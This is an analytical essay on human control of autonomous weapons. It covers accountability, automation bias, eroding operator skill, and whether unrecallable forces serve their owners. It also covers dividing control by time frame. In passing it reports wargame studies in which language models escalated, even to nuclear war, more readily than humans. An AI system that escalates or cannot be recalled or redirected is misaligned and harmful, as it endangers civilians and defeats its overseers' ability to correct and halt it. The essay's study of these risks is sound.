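A *fail-safe actor* is a person who stops a weapon that is about to attack civilians by mistake. People and machines err in different ways, so an attentive, properly involved person guards against disastrous mistakes that a weapon could make even if its average record is better than that of soldiers. But human involvement can also do harm. Operators who have learned to distrust a system may ignore accurate information or override the system without good reason, a tendency that Boulanin and colleagues call under-trust.

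An *accountability attractor* is someone whom a court could hold responsible if a weapon did something that would be a war crime if a human did it. Criminal liability requires intent or knowledge. If a weapon attacks civilians because of a bizarre recognition error, the commander can plead that nobody could have foreseen it. The programmers, the manufacturer and the officials who reviewed the weapon can plead that they had only limited roles, and all of them may be telling the truth. State compensation would not fill this gap, because it repairs harm without punishing individuals and declaring that what they did was wrong, as criminal law does.

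Susanne Burri, a philosopher, replies that a conscientious commander uses such weapons only where the weapons can identify the conditions under which killing is permissible, and that a commander who uses them elsewhere is to blame for the result. Filler blames any gap in accountability on institutions' choices. He adds that a system's logs can give investigators a detailed record of the information it processed and the options it rejected. These replies deal with a careless commander. A commander who took every reasonable precaution and was still wrong might escape punishment, but so might a soldier who made an honest and reasonable mistake with a rifle.

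A *moral agency enactor* ensures that a human intention lies behind each decision to take a life. Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, argues that people at war must still acknowledge their enemies as persons, and that when a machine picks the target, nobody has decided whether that person should live or die. Burri answers that such a machine is no more disrespectful than a lion hunting its prey. Her comparison shows that the machine isn't disrespectful, but it doesn't settle whether the people who sent it were.

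One rule for all weapons would serve these roles badly. If a person had to approve every engagement, ships could not use automatic missile defences, which few people object to. If control at the planning stage were always enough, as the Dutch government has argued, a Harpy could hunt for hours among civilians. The same scholars therefore vary the required control according to what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. They make the two most demanding levels the default and allow lower levels only if states agree on specific exceptions. Features that make a weapon harder to predict, such as loitering, learning or operating in a swarm, count against an exception.

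| What the machine does | What a person does | Where the proposal allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out the attack | Selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| Suggests targets | Chooses which to attack | By default |
| Selects targets | Approves them before the attack | By agreed exception, such as for targets that planners chose in advance, or in seas and deserts without civilians |
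| Selects and attacks targets | Supervises and can abort the attack | By agreed exception, and only for defence against objects such as missiles |
| Selects and attacks targets | Has no part after activation | Nowhere, unless the limits on time and area are so tight that people can reliably be said to have made the targeting decisions |

The British Brimstone missile is a hard case. In one mode, it searches an area that the operator has marked out and picks a target there. The missile cannot loiter, so the operator must be confident that the area contains valid targets, but the missile still makes the final choice, and the proposal's supporters would not exempt it. An earlier version had only this autonomous mode, which did not meet the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement to modify the missiles so that a person could select the target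 with a laser.

These levels rank the positions people occupy, but a person in a highly ranked position may not exercise much control. The proposal's supporters recognise this, and ask for machines that can explain their recommendations and operators who know the machines' limits. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the US Defense Department should stop evaluating AI by whether a human is in or on the loop, and should instead consider how far humans keep control of the whole process.

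### Automation bias and failing attention

Competent people can develop automation bias while trying to use their time well. An operator who has checked a hundred recommendations and found them all correct learns that checking rarely achieves anything, and turns to other work. Boulanin and colleagues cite research showing that operators are less likely to monitor a system properly the more reliable they believe it is. The risk is greatest when they have several tasks or machines. Improving a machine can therefore lead people to check it less carefully, when its remaining errors are rare enough to surprise them.

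*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, shares Wood's premise that pressing a fire button without understanding the situation is not control. The usual remedy is better design and training. Designers can let operators see what information a system used and why it recommends a target, and instructors can teach the mistakes it tends to make. This helps an operator who has time to read the explanation, but does little for one who has only a few seconds. The explanation is also a machine output, and a trusting operator may accept it without checking.

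Attention can fail even when operators do not trust a machine too much. People struggle to stay attentive when they watch a process that nearly always runs itself, and someone who has not followed events may be unable to grasp them in time in an emergency. Researchers call this an out-of-the-loop control problem, although the operator may formally be on the loop. Boulanin and colleagues relate that after two friendly-fire incidents in 2003, a commander of Patriot air defence units described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and asked how to establish vigilance at the proper time.

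Organisations can require people to act at set points instead of only watching. In *Losing the Loop*, a two-part essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) consider passive monitoring insufficient and recommend compulsory reviews and planned points of intervention. But a crew under attack by an anti-ship missile has no time for a review, so it has to use its judgment earlier, when it decides whether to switch on the automatic mode and what the gun may fire at.

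### Loss of skill

Operators who do intervene may no longer have the skill to do so. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial process control, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote that experienced operators adjust a process by hand with few movements and bring it smoothly to the new level, while inexperienced operators overshoot and make it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring an automatic system may perform like an inexperienced one when taking over.

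Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, and they may need to take unusual actions to fix it. Bainbridge concluded that they therefore need more skill than usual, when automation has left them with less. She found a second irony in designers who regard people as unreliable and try to remove them from the system, but still leave them the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. These tasks are often an arbitrary collection, and the designers may give little thought to helping people perform them.

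Massie, though enthusiastic about autonomy, took up Bainbridge's argument. A person who is supposed to override a system may need all the skill and awareness required to do the job without it. If an air force adopts automation to save on staff, keeping such people ready could cancel much of the saving. Filler, drawing on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, extends the point to moral judgment, which also depends on practice and may weaken when officers mostly follow checklists and prompts.

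Regular practice by hand or in simulators can preserve these skills. Massie wanted significant spending on training and simulation to prepare commanders to give machines more autonomy, whereas the loss of skill calls for practice in taking autonomy back from them. Such practice works for tasks that people can still perform, such as planning a route or identifying a vehicle, but it can't restore human control over a task that is too fast for people.

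### Choices that the machine narrows first

Planning tools can reduce human control without firing anything, as can the target-recommending software that worries Wood. In the first part of their essay, Annett and Giordano describe how this happens as software does more of the work. At first it collects data and makes recommendations, and people still decide. Later it filters the information, ranks the options and structures the decision before anyone sees it. The commander keeps the authority to decide, but the software has already partly determined the decision, and the pace of operations leaves little time to reconsider. Much of the influence passes to the people who designed, programmed and authorised the system, which makes it harder to establish who was responsible for the outcome.

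For example, a planning program might generate several hundred ways to attack a supply line, rank them by speed and show the commander the fastest three. A plan to wait two days for better intelligence would rank too low to be shown. The commander could study the three plans carefully, reject the top-ranked one and still never learn that waiting had been an option.

Annett and Giordano also warn of a feedback loop, in which a force judges the effects of its decisions with the same data systems that informed them. For example, if software mislabels a warehouse as an ammunition depot, it will record one fewer depot after an air strike on the building, and the campaign will appear to be going well. Unless someone checks what the building contained, the force will become more confident in the software because of its error.

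Human staffs also discard options before a briefing, but a commander can ask staff officers what they left out, and the officers may disagree with one another. A program allows a comparable check only if its designers have made the discarded options and the ranking criteria visible. Annett and Giordano call the cognitive effects of such systems measurable but report no measurements. They also say that early intelligence and surveillance systems have already narrowed the choices people perceive, but they name no examples. Their account of the mechanism is plausible, though it does not indicate how often the mechanism changes a decision.

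In the second part of the essay, Annett and Giordano propose transparent outputs, auditable decision logs, and compulsory human checkpoints when a situation escalates past a set threshold. They also state that risk rises when human engagement weakens, not simply because autonomy increases. This implies that a well-designed organisation could automate more without losing control, which is close to the view of the defenders of delegation.

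Filler argues that as people become less able to react during an attack, they must exercise judgment earlier, by taking more care over the rules of engagement, the limits on the system and the decision to authorise it. A commander who authorises a system to attack certain categories of target within defined limits has delegated the execution and kept the responsibility, but one who treats the machine's output as an authoritative decision has abdicated that responsibility. Filler adds that refusing to use a more precise system may also lead to civilian deaths, so avoiding automation does not in itself make a commander blameless.

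### Judgment about an attack or about a class of attacks

Even if better design and training solved every problem of attention and skill, Filler and Roff would still disagree about whether a commander controls an attack by a weapon that is working properly within its limits. Filler thinks it can be enough to judge a class of attacks beforehand, while Roff and Moyes require judgment about the particular attack.

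Armed forces distinguish the strategic level of war, the operational level of campaigns and the tactical level of individual fights. Roff and Moyes hold that people must exercise control at the tactical level, and that orders from the higher levels cannot replace it. They base this on Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions to protect civilians. They infer that humans must make this judgment for each attack, and that a weapon may not go from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. Otherwise, they fear, new technology will broaden the meaning of "attack" until a single approval covers strikes in places the commander knows almost nothing about.

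Roff and Moyes's standard still allows people to make judgments about classes of objects. They accept that one attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and that the law does not fix how far apart these may be or how long the attack may last. Releasing a CBU-105 could therefore count as a single attack, even though no one chose a vehicle for each warhead.

Lawyers also disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. Some hold that it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues hold that it begins at activation, because from then on the weapon endangers anything in its area that fits the target profile. On this view, a nine-hour Harpy flight could be one attack, and the user would have a duty throughout to do everything feasible to call it off if a target proved not to be military. But one human decision would then cover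 nine hours of searching, and Roff and Moyes want to prevent an attack from being stretched in this way. Boulanin and colleagues would limit the duration and area of the flight to keep the user's original assumptions valid.

The dispute matters more in practice for some classes of target than for others. Warships and incoming missiles are military by nature and stay that way, so judging the class is nearly as good as judging each one. A bridge is a lawful target only while it contributes to military action and its destruction offers a definite advantage, and both can change within hours. Commanders must also weigh the expected civilian harm against the attack's military advantage. A user who does not know which target the weapon will find, or who will be nearby, can make only a general estimate. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the law seems to require human supervision in all but the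 most static and predictable settings.

Some lawyers expect better technology to remove these difficulties, so that users of more capable weapons will need less control during an attack. Others argue that the law requires human judgment however capable the weapon is. Trials could show how often circumstances change between activation and attack, and how often a weapon detects the change, but they could not settle an objection that Boulanin and colleagues raise about mercy. A soldier may choose to spare an enemy whom the law would allow them to kill. Engineers might program a weapon to hold fire when it recognises a white flag, but if no one supervised the weapon, no one could decide to spare an enemy who had not raised one.

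## Whether armed forces need humans in charge to be of military use

Most objections to automation concern law, morality or the limits of human attention. A government could dismiss all of them and still have a selfish reason to keep people in charge, because a force that nobody directs may be of little use to its own country. The strength of this reason depends partly on what it means for humans to be in charge.

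### Three meanings of "humans must remain in charge"

The phrase can express a moral and legal demand, an assumption used in designing armed forces, or a prediction about what commanders will choose. Each needs its own evidence, but people often defend one with reasons that support another.

The moral and legal demand is that people keep authority over force whether or not this helps them win. The law of war, which binds persons, supports this demand, as do arguments about accountability and respect for an enemy's life. Officials sometimes state the demand as if it were a fact. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, the second of three essays on AI in war, Hill and Gerras (2024), professors at the US Army War College, quote Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense: "There is always a human responsible for the use of force. Full stop." Her statement expresses a policy, which can fail.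 In their third essay, Hill and Gerras warn against confusing what people should not do with what they cannot do, since armies have often done things they should not.

Designers may instead adopt human authority as a premise. For example, the U.S. Air Force's *USAF Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009 to 2047*, in a passage that Grant quotes in Air & Space Forces Magazine, states that "Humans will retain the ability to change the level of autonomy" to suit the mission. An engineer can infer from this that the aircraft needs a setting that people can change, a link through which they can change it, and someone with the authority to do so. But the premise does not show that an operator under attack will have time to change the setting, that the link will survive jamming, or that an air force built this way will beat one built differently. Even with a complete design, only trials can show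 whether people can exercise the control it provides for.

One prediction is that commanders and political leaders will keep their authority because they want it and lose little by keeping it. Studies of how armed forces use AI and analysis of leaders' incentives can support this prediction. Whether leaders are right to keep their authority is a separate question. The prediction could fail if the first side to give up control won a war by doing so.

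A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. Hill and Gerras call the moral case against empowered military AI compelling but reject the prediction. Many campaigners for a treaty make the moral demand because they doubt the prediction. The argument from military usefulness matters to all of them because it gives a reason for human authority that even a commander without moral scruples could accept.

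### From political purpose to human authority

The argument has four steps.

1. A state uses force to serve a political purpose, such as regaining territory or making an enemy stop an attack.
2. Purposes change during a war, as allies join or leave, costs rise, and enemies make offers.
3. A force that nobody can redirect, restrain or halt keeps pursuing the purpose it began with.
4. Such a force therefore becomes less useful to its owner as the war goes on, and may end up working against the owner's aims.

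The second step has good support. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023), a study of why military automation so often disappoints, describes war aims as "ambiguous, contested, and evolving" in practice, despite what war colleges recommend. Factions within a government disagree about what they are fighting for and what terms they would accept, and they keep disagreeing after the war begins. Lindsay also distinguishes winning battles from settling disputes. A programmer can model a battle as a game in which the winner destroys more than it loses, and a machine may become excellent at that game, but it is much less clear how the machine's victories would persuade a society to accept defeat.

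The third step needs a time limit, because armies find shells useful even though they cannot be recalled once fired. Suppose a government has a one in a hundred chance, on any given day of a war, of needing to call off a certain kind of attack. The chance that this happens during a missile's ten-minute flight is about one in 14,000. For a swarm of drones that hunts for thirty days, it is about one in four, and the swarm could do far more damage in the meantime. The argument is therefore strong against forces that would be out of control for weeks but weak against munitions that are out of control for minutes.

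It also applies only to systems that people cannot redirect. The third step poses no problem for the owner of a drone that chooses its own route and targets but returns when ordered to.

### Ceasefires, escalation, friendly fire and deception

Much of the value of force in bargaining depends on its owner being able to promise that it will end. A ceasefire shows this most clearly. Suppose two governments agree to stop firing at noon, but one of them has loitering munitions in the air that it cannot recall. Any strike after noon breaks the agreement, and the other side cannot tell whether it was deliberate. Even before noon, the government is in a weaker position because it cannot credibly offer to stop its weapons in exchange for concessions. To keep such a promise, it needs a recall order that arrives in time or a timer that shuts the munitions down, but it does not need a person to approve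 each shot beforehand.

Escalation depends on where people send machines as well as on what the machines do there. In *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context* (2023), Jonathan Panter, a former US naval officer, thinks that the American response to losing drones is a poor guide to what would happen with warships. The United States did not retaliate militarily when Iran shot down a Global Hawk surveillance drone in 2019, or when Russian jets forced a Reaper drone into the Black Sea in March 2023. If leaders believe that losing an empty vessel matters little, they may send such vessels closer to an enemy's coast, where the enemy may take them for preparations for an attack. Small underwater craft that carry only sonar could alarm a nuclear power more than an armed ship would, because they might reveal its missile submarines and make it fear losing its missiles unless it used them first. Some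 vessels that look empty will also have small crews aboard, so an attacker who means to destroy only equipment could kill sailors.

Leaders who realise that they have alarmed an opponent need to be able to pull the vessels back. Human authority does not guarantee that they will, since people have escalated plenty of crises without machines. The evidence that machines would do worse is weak. The Strategist's *The danger of AI in war* (2024) reports that language models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were more likely than humans to escalate in wargames, even to nuclear war. Those models are long out of date, and a chatbot playing a national leader differs from a system that a navy has built and tested. Leaders would need to be able to recall the vessels even if machines were no more likely than humans to escalate, because they may change their minds about a risk after taking it.

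The risk of friendly fire is a strong military reason to be able to halt and correct machines between engagements. If an air defence battery mistakes a returning fighter for a missile, every other battery with the same software may soon make the same mistake. Unless the force can order all of them to hold fire, it may lose several aircraft or have to ground its own planes. Whether a person should identify each target is a separate question. People also shoot down their own side, and only a comparison of error rates under similar conditions could show whether people or machines do so less often.

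Deception makes it dangerous to leave a machine's instructions unchanged for long. Lindsay expects enemies to corrupt the data that military AI depends on, and to move the fighting to places and kinds of target it was not trained for. People must then decide what they want in a situation they had not considered, including whether to withdraw the machines. In Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, a participant in Pentagon wargames describes a worse possibility, in which a cyberattack turns a fleet of drones against its owner. Afghan soldiers sometimes attacked the American troops they served beside, but human betrayals tend to stay local, and these could not spread through an army as fast as a software update. The article therefore recommends keeping some older, stand-alone equipment and training troops to navigate, communicate and fight without computers.

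The same case shows that control creates a vulnerability, because an enemy can jam or imitate the link that lets a commander recall a drone. This was one objection to adding a data link to the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System. An owner may reasonably prefer a short-lived weapon that accepts no new orders to one that anyone able to forge orders could control. The choice is harder for a long campaign, because a force that accepts no new orders is safe from forged ones but can't be redirected if its purpose changes.

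### Lindsay on institutions and judgment

Lindsay gives a reason to doubt that machines could take over setting purposes. He divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, which includes recognising a vehicle in a photograph as well as forecasting the weather. Judgment means ranking possible outcomes by how much one wants them. A forecasting program can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet. As prediction gets easier, data and judgment become more valuable, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

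Companies use AI most successfully where they have already solved the problems of data and judgment. If an "if X, then Y" rule covers the decision, and plenty of records show what X looks like, a machine can run the whole process. Stable institutions make this possible through shared standards, enforceable contracts and agreed goals. War tends to destroy these conditions. Lindsay finds that most of the eight conditions for successful machine learning compiled by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell are hard to meet in combat. One is that whatever the machine is learning should not change quickly. If AI speeds up war, as its advocates hope, it will make that condition harder to meet. The condition that errors be tolerable is easier to meet, since commanders accept many mistakes, though not in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation.

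His historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's project to shoot down ballistic missiles with a largely automated system. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from its advisory panel on battle-management software because he thought nobody could make the software trustworthy. Its designers would have to guess the characteristics of enemy missiles and decoys, and they could never test it under realistic conditions. Other military software became reliable because people repaired it in use. During the Vietnam War, some programmers left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers, and others flew by helicopter to navy ships. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

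Lindsay concludes that automation is most promising in logistics, administration and other routine work, and that forces which rely more on AI will need more people to maintain, adapt and supervise it. His argument also explains why some automatic weapons succeed. Defending a ship against missiles is a narrow problem with a stable goal, and the crew makes the necessary judgments before switching the gun to automatic.

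Part of Lindsay's argument is dated because it equates current AI with automated prediction. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* describes systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions. A chatbot might suggest when to visit Italy, while an agentic system would book the flights and the hotel. In war, such a system might make battlefield decisions and need a person only for final approval. It would combine prediction with action and choose many intermediate goals. Someone would still have to decide the purpose of the campaign. If a cabinet were divided over which outcomes it preferred, the system's ability to rank outcomes would not settle whose ranking to use.

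### What insiders told King

For *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), Anthony King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, interviewed more than 120 people who work with military AI in the United States, Britain and Israel. He finds that armed forces have used AI mainly to process more data than people can, and faster, so that commanders understand the battlefield better. AI helps armed forces plan, find targets and conduct cyber operations, but he does not expect it to replace commanders or combatants. He sees a larger change in organisation, as civilian technologists move into operational headquarters and work beside military staff.

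This supports the prediction that humans will stay in charge, at least for the past decade and in three countries with close ties. King also rejects the popular idea of human-machine teams if it implies an equal partnership, according to *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation*, Jacobin's review of his book. *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), a smaller study of British battlefield command that also drew on interviews, found that practitioners and legal experts were concerned about technical limits, legal accountability and the role of private companies. It predicts that AI will reshape command posts, though the change will not be linear.

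Interviews are better evidence of what people use a tool for than of how much it influences them. Alberts reported that commanders often believe they are running an operation in one way when they are running it in another, and in an interview they would describe what they believe. The Jacobin review suggests that corporate software may reshape combat judgment while armed forces preserve just enough procedural human control to deflect responsibility. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy brief, presents the same concern as "distributed agency", in which a person and a machine produce a choice together and either may contribute most of it. King's findings show that people still hold the commanding positions, but not how much of each decision those people make.

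### Drexler on strategic decisions

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler (2019) argues that competition puts only weak pressure on leaders to hand their highest decisions to AI. This runs against a common fear that leaders who hesitate to do so will lose to those who don't. Drexler reaches his conclusion even though he assumes AI far more capable than any that existed when he wrote.

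Drexler separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. In guiding missiles or trading shares, a fraction of a second can decide the result, and he expects competition to push people into letting machines act directly. In strategy, the quality of a decision matters more than its speed, the stakes are higher, and the criteria are often unclear. A system able to make excellent strategic decisions could also suggest several excellent options, and a leader could choose among them with little delay. Handing over the choice as well would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits. Drexler therefore expects senior leaders to keep their authority unless someone more powerful removes them.

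Slow deliberation can also produce fast responses. American planners revised US nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for an immediate counterstrike. Leaders can approve a conditional plan in advance, and in an emergency they can quickly choose by instinct from a list of good options. Drexler thinks events will rarely demand a complete rethink of strategy faster than any human could manage.

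A leader who chooses by instinct from a machine's list has less control than it appears. Annett and Giordano described how software can settle much of a decision by ranking and filtering the options before anyone sees them. Drexler's partial answer is to have the system describe the costs, benefits and risks of each option without trying to steer the choice. The system would also apply Pareto criteria, discarding an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Waiting two days for better intelligence would stay on the list because it is safer, though slower. However, the list might become very long, and somebody would have to shorten it.

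Drexler's argument has more trouble with decisions that are both tactical and strategic. A decision to fire on an approaching aircraft is made at tactical speed, but it may have major strategic consequences if the aircraft belongs to a nuclear power. Drexler shows why leaders need not give machines the decisions that reach them, but he is less reassuring about fast decisions made elsewhere, which could settle the matter before leaders can act.

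### The objection from speed

In its 2009 Flight Plan, the US Air Force anticipated that by 2047 an uncrewed aircraft would observe, evaluate and act within micro- or nanoseconds, according to Computerwoche's *U.S. Air Force foretells drone that can make attack decisions*. People would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring AI as it made combat decisions within legal and policy limits, without necessarily needing human input. The plan scheduled automatic target engagement for some time between 2015 and 2025. The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) replaced the Flight Plan in February of that year, but the reasoning behind the earlier plan, that people cannot react fast enough to approve such decisions, remains influential.

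Saturation attacks make the problem worse, even when a person would have time to judge any single missile. If forty missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs five seconds to judge each one, the operator can deal with only twelve. Adding operators helps only until they begin to duplicate or contradict one another's decisions. An enemy who knows that a person must approve every interception can calculate how many missiles it takes to overwhelm that person, and cheap drones make such an attack more attractive.

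Jamming makes human approval impossible by cutting the link to the operator. American crews flew Reapers over Afghanistan through satellite links that nobody seriously tried to disrupt, but Grant pointed out that an enemy with modern defences could hack or disrupt them. An aircraft that needs permission to act must return home or circle uselessly when it loses its link. In *Unmanned Mission Command*, Tim McGeehan argues that commanders have grown addicted to the connectivity that lets them direct subordinates in detail. He wants the US Navy to return to mission command, in which a commander states the intent and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it, and to give machines the same latitude.

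Rivals may also accept less human involvement. Hill and Gerras expect Russia and China to pursue AI that makes lethal decisions independently, because their working-age populations are shrinking, their rulers fear a coup, and they worry about an American lead. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, described the consequence: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." He would let people supervise the AI but thought intervening would be fatal.

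Fear of a coup supports a different conclusion from the one Hill and Gerras draw. A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines because soldiers might disobey wants more control over his forces, so he would have little interest in machines he could not command. His chain of command would include fewer humans, but he might have more power than before.

### Hill and Gerras on humans with AI

The usual answer to the objection from speed is to pair people with machines. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras reconstruct the reasoning. People and machines each have valuable abilities that the other lacks, so together they have a larger set of abilities than either has alone. Advocates of pairing infer that together they will also perform better than either would alone. Hill and Gerras accept the premises for the sake of argument but deny that better performance follows, because performance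 also depends on the conditions in which people and machines have to work.

A human reviewer can catch some of a machine's errors and still reduce the number of correct responses. In a hypothetical case, a machine facing a hundred incoming objects handles ninety correctly and ten wrongly. A reviewer corrects five of the ten errors, but the delay makes twenty of the correct responses come too late. Together they get seventy-five right, compared with ninety for the machine alone. If the machine's errors were wrongful attacks, adding the reviewer also reduces those. Whether to keep the reviewer therefore depends on the commander's priorities as well as the numbers. A commander who cared mainly about stopping missiles would remove the reviewer, while one who feared shooting down an airliner might keep them.

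Hill and Gerras predict that when decisions arrive faster than reviewers can examine them, a backlog will form and reviewers will improvise to clear it. They may approve recommendations in bundles without knowing what each bundle contains, defer to the machine, or change its settings without permission, for example so that it handles more decisions without asking a person. Everyone can still report that a human is in the loop while reviewers take these shortcuts. In a tightly connected system, one shortcut can cause failures far from the person who took it.

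Their evidence for deference is testimony from Israeli intelligence officers who used Lavender, a system that reportedly selected bombing targets in Gaza. One described spending twenty seconds on each target and serving only as a "stamp of approval". This evidence is not a measurement, and it does not quite fit the objection from speed, because the officers described a backlog of thousands of software-generated targets rather than incoming missiles. Their commanders could have demanded fewer targets or slower checks. The critique is strongest where the enemy sets the pace, as in missile defence, because commanders there have no such remedy.

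Hill and Gerras conclude that armed forces will probably build AI that kills without human intervention, and that the United States should lead in developing it. They call for rigorous tests of such AI against the best human experts in complex simulated battles, but admit that this work has barely begun. They also want arms control to stop the spread of systems without safety controls. Their proposals would still leave people to decide what these machines may do, but they reject the belief that a person can usefully approve each action.

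### Authority over ends and limits

The argument that armed forces need human control to be useful therefore conflicts less with the objection that humans are too slow than advocates of either suppose. A force must fire within seconds to survive a missile attack, but its purposes usually change over hours, days or weeks, and it needs new goals and limits only at that rate. A ship's crew can leave a gun in automatic mode for the minute of the attack and switch it off when the ceasefire begins. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved* reports a compromise in which one operator would oversee a fleet of small, largely self-directing aircraft while a human still decided on airstrikes. An air force might keep that restriction on airstrikes for legal or moral reasons. The owner must be able to redirect the fleet for it to stay useful, but that is no general reason for a human to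 approve every strike.

Two conflicts remain. Jamming can cut people off from machines for so long that the purpose of the mission changes, so the owner must either set limits so tight that the machines achieve little or risk their continuing a cancelled mission. Many engagements, each within its limits and too fast for people to review, may also add up to an escalation that no one chose. Dividing control by time frame is one proposed answer to the second conflict, provided that the slower decision-makers notice the escalation in time.

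The argument also concerns only whether a force serves its owner's purposes. A government that wanted to terrorise a city would find an obedient force more useful than a disobedient one. Anyone who cares about the people being attacked still needs the moral and legal demand.

### Forces that nobody can recall

Panter, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, explains why a state might sometimes want a force it cannot recall. In a crisis between nuclear powers, neither side wants war and each suspects the other of bluffing. One side can make its threat believable by creating a dangerous situation and giving up its own ability to end it, so that only the opponent can avert disaster. An autonomous ship with no means of recall would be well suited to this, because a state could send it through a blockade and leave the other side to decide whether to fire first.

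Here the value comes from being unable to change course, which contradicts the fourth step of the usefulness argument. But the gain depends on how likely the opponent is to back down. Suppose that a state gains 10 if its opponent backs down, loses 5 if it backs down itself, and loses 100 if neither does. With a ship that it can recall, the opponent backs down half the time, and the state gains 2.5 on average. With a ship that it cannot recall, the opponent backs down nine times in ten, but the state loses 1 on average because it loses 100 the remaining time. The opponent would have to back down more than about 93 per cent of the time for the unrecallable ship to be the better choice. These figures are made up, but whenever disaster is far worse than retreat, giving up the ability to recall the ship is worthwhile only if the opponent almost always backs down.

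Giving up the ability to recall an uncrewed ship gives a state leverage only if the opponent believes it has done so. Panter notes that an observer may be unable to tell a ship without a recall link from one with a remote operator, and that a state could claim to have no means of recall while secretly keeping one. Once everyone knows that such bluffs are possible, opponents may not believe a state that really has given up control, and it then bears the whole risk without the leverage. Even a believed threat is weak when no crew is at risk. If states tend not to retaliate for lost drones, the opponent can sink the ship with little fear of reprisal. Lindsay adds that sending robots may suggest that their owner is unwilling to suffer casualties, which would make the threat less convincing.

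A machine that retaliated automatically after a nuclear attack would avoid some of these weaknesses, since its threat would not depend on the survival of one ship. Lindsay cites the film *Dr Strangelove*, in which people give a machine that power to strengthen deterrence and it causes the war it was meant to prevent. The owner of such a machine wants the opponent to believe that it cannot be stopped, but would want to switch it off if it started by mistake, or if the opponent attacked anyway and then offered to surrender. The owner would therefore prefer a machine with a hidden switch, which works as a commitment only while the opponent does not suspect that the switch exists.

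## How control can be divided by time frame

Most owners want to be able to redirect their forces without making them too slow to survive an attack. Dividing control by time frame is an attempt to achieve both. Designers sort decisions by how soon they must be made, give the urgent ones to machines, and leave people to set the machines' goals and limits.

People similarly divide their own decisions by time frame. The textbook chapter *Hierarchical Control* gives the example of a student who takes a university course for the sake of a long-term career but has to answer an exam question within minutes. The career plan determines which exam the student sits, but the student doesn't use it to answer the questions.

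### Goals down, reports up

A navy might use a dozen surveillance drones to watch a strait. Software in each drone adjusts its control surfaces many times a second. Slower software plans the drone's path for the next minute, and every half hour a program for the whole group divides the strait into search areas. An officer decides each morning what the group should look for. Each of these is a layer of control, and together they repeat a cycle.

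1. The officer gives the group a goal, such as finding minelayers, and bounds, such as staying 20 kilometres from a neighbour's coast.
2. The group program turns this into smaller goals, one search area for each drone, and passes on the bounds that apply there.
3. Each drone chooses its own path and manoeuvres without asking anyone.
4. The drones send back what they find, and the group program condenses it into a report of ships seen, areas covered and drones lost.
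5. The officer reads the report, then leaves the orders as they are, changes the goal or bounds, or recalls the group.

The officer acts only at the joint between two layers, where people and machines exchange information and control can be transferred, and never decides whether a drone should turn left. The term "joint" comes from *A framework for describing interaction between human operators* (Lundberg and Johansson, 2020), which examines air traffic control and drone traffic management. Lundberg and Johansson identify three points that matter at a joint: a perception point, when the operator can receive information about the process; a decision point, when the operator can choose what to do; and an action point, when the operator can still affect the process.

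Organisations often set the times of reports and decisions by routine. If the drones' report arrives at nine each morning and the officer's planning meeting is at eight, the officer always acts on the previous day's report. Events already in motion also limit when a decision is useful. Two aircraft that need the same runway are in conflict only until one is clear of it, so a controller has to see the conflict, decide and give an instruction before then. Lundberg and Johansson call the period over which an operator can foresee such events the look-ahead time.

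They also contrast two ways of controlling a process. A person can correct it continuously, as a driver does with a steering wheel, or build a structure that keeps it within limits. Someone canoeing down rapids does some of both. Layered control relies mainly on structure, because the officer's limits have to restrain the drones while the officer is busy with something else.

Many connections between layers don't need a person, and nobody could usefully intervene between a drone's path software and its rudder. People are most useful between the layers that decide which goals are worth reaching and the layers that work out how to reach them. NIST draws this line in its layered design, where the higher levels define the goals that the lower levels seek.

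### Layers in engineering

Supervisory control, the simplest version of the idea, has two layers, a person and a computer. It developed partly from work on underwater machines, which Sheridan and Verplank reviewed in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Sound takes about two seconds to travel through three kilometres of seawater, so a person steering an untethered vehicle at that depth through a sonar link would see the result of each command about four seconds after giving it. Under supervisory control, a computer on the vehicle handles the task for short periods and in restricted conditions. The person monitors it, gives it new instructions from time to time and can take manual control.

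Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* describes a remote-controlled arm called SUPERMAN that worked this way. The operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and the machine handled the well-defined ones. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator would guide the arm to the nut and start a short program. The arm would grip the nut, give it half a turn and pull. If the nut resisted, the arm would let go, turn back and try again. Once the nut came free, the computer would return control to the operator, who could also take over at any moment by pressing a stop button or pulling on a control stick. The machine responded to forces on its grip within each turn, while the operator worked at the pace of whole tasks.

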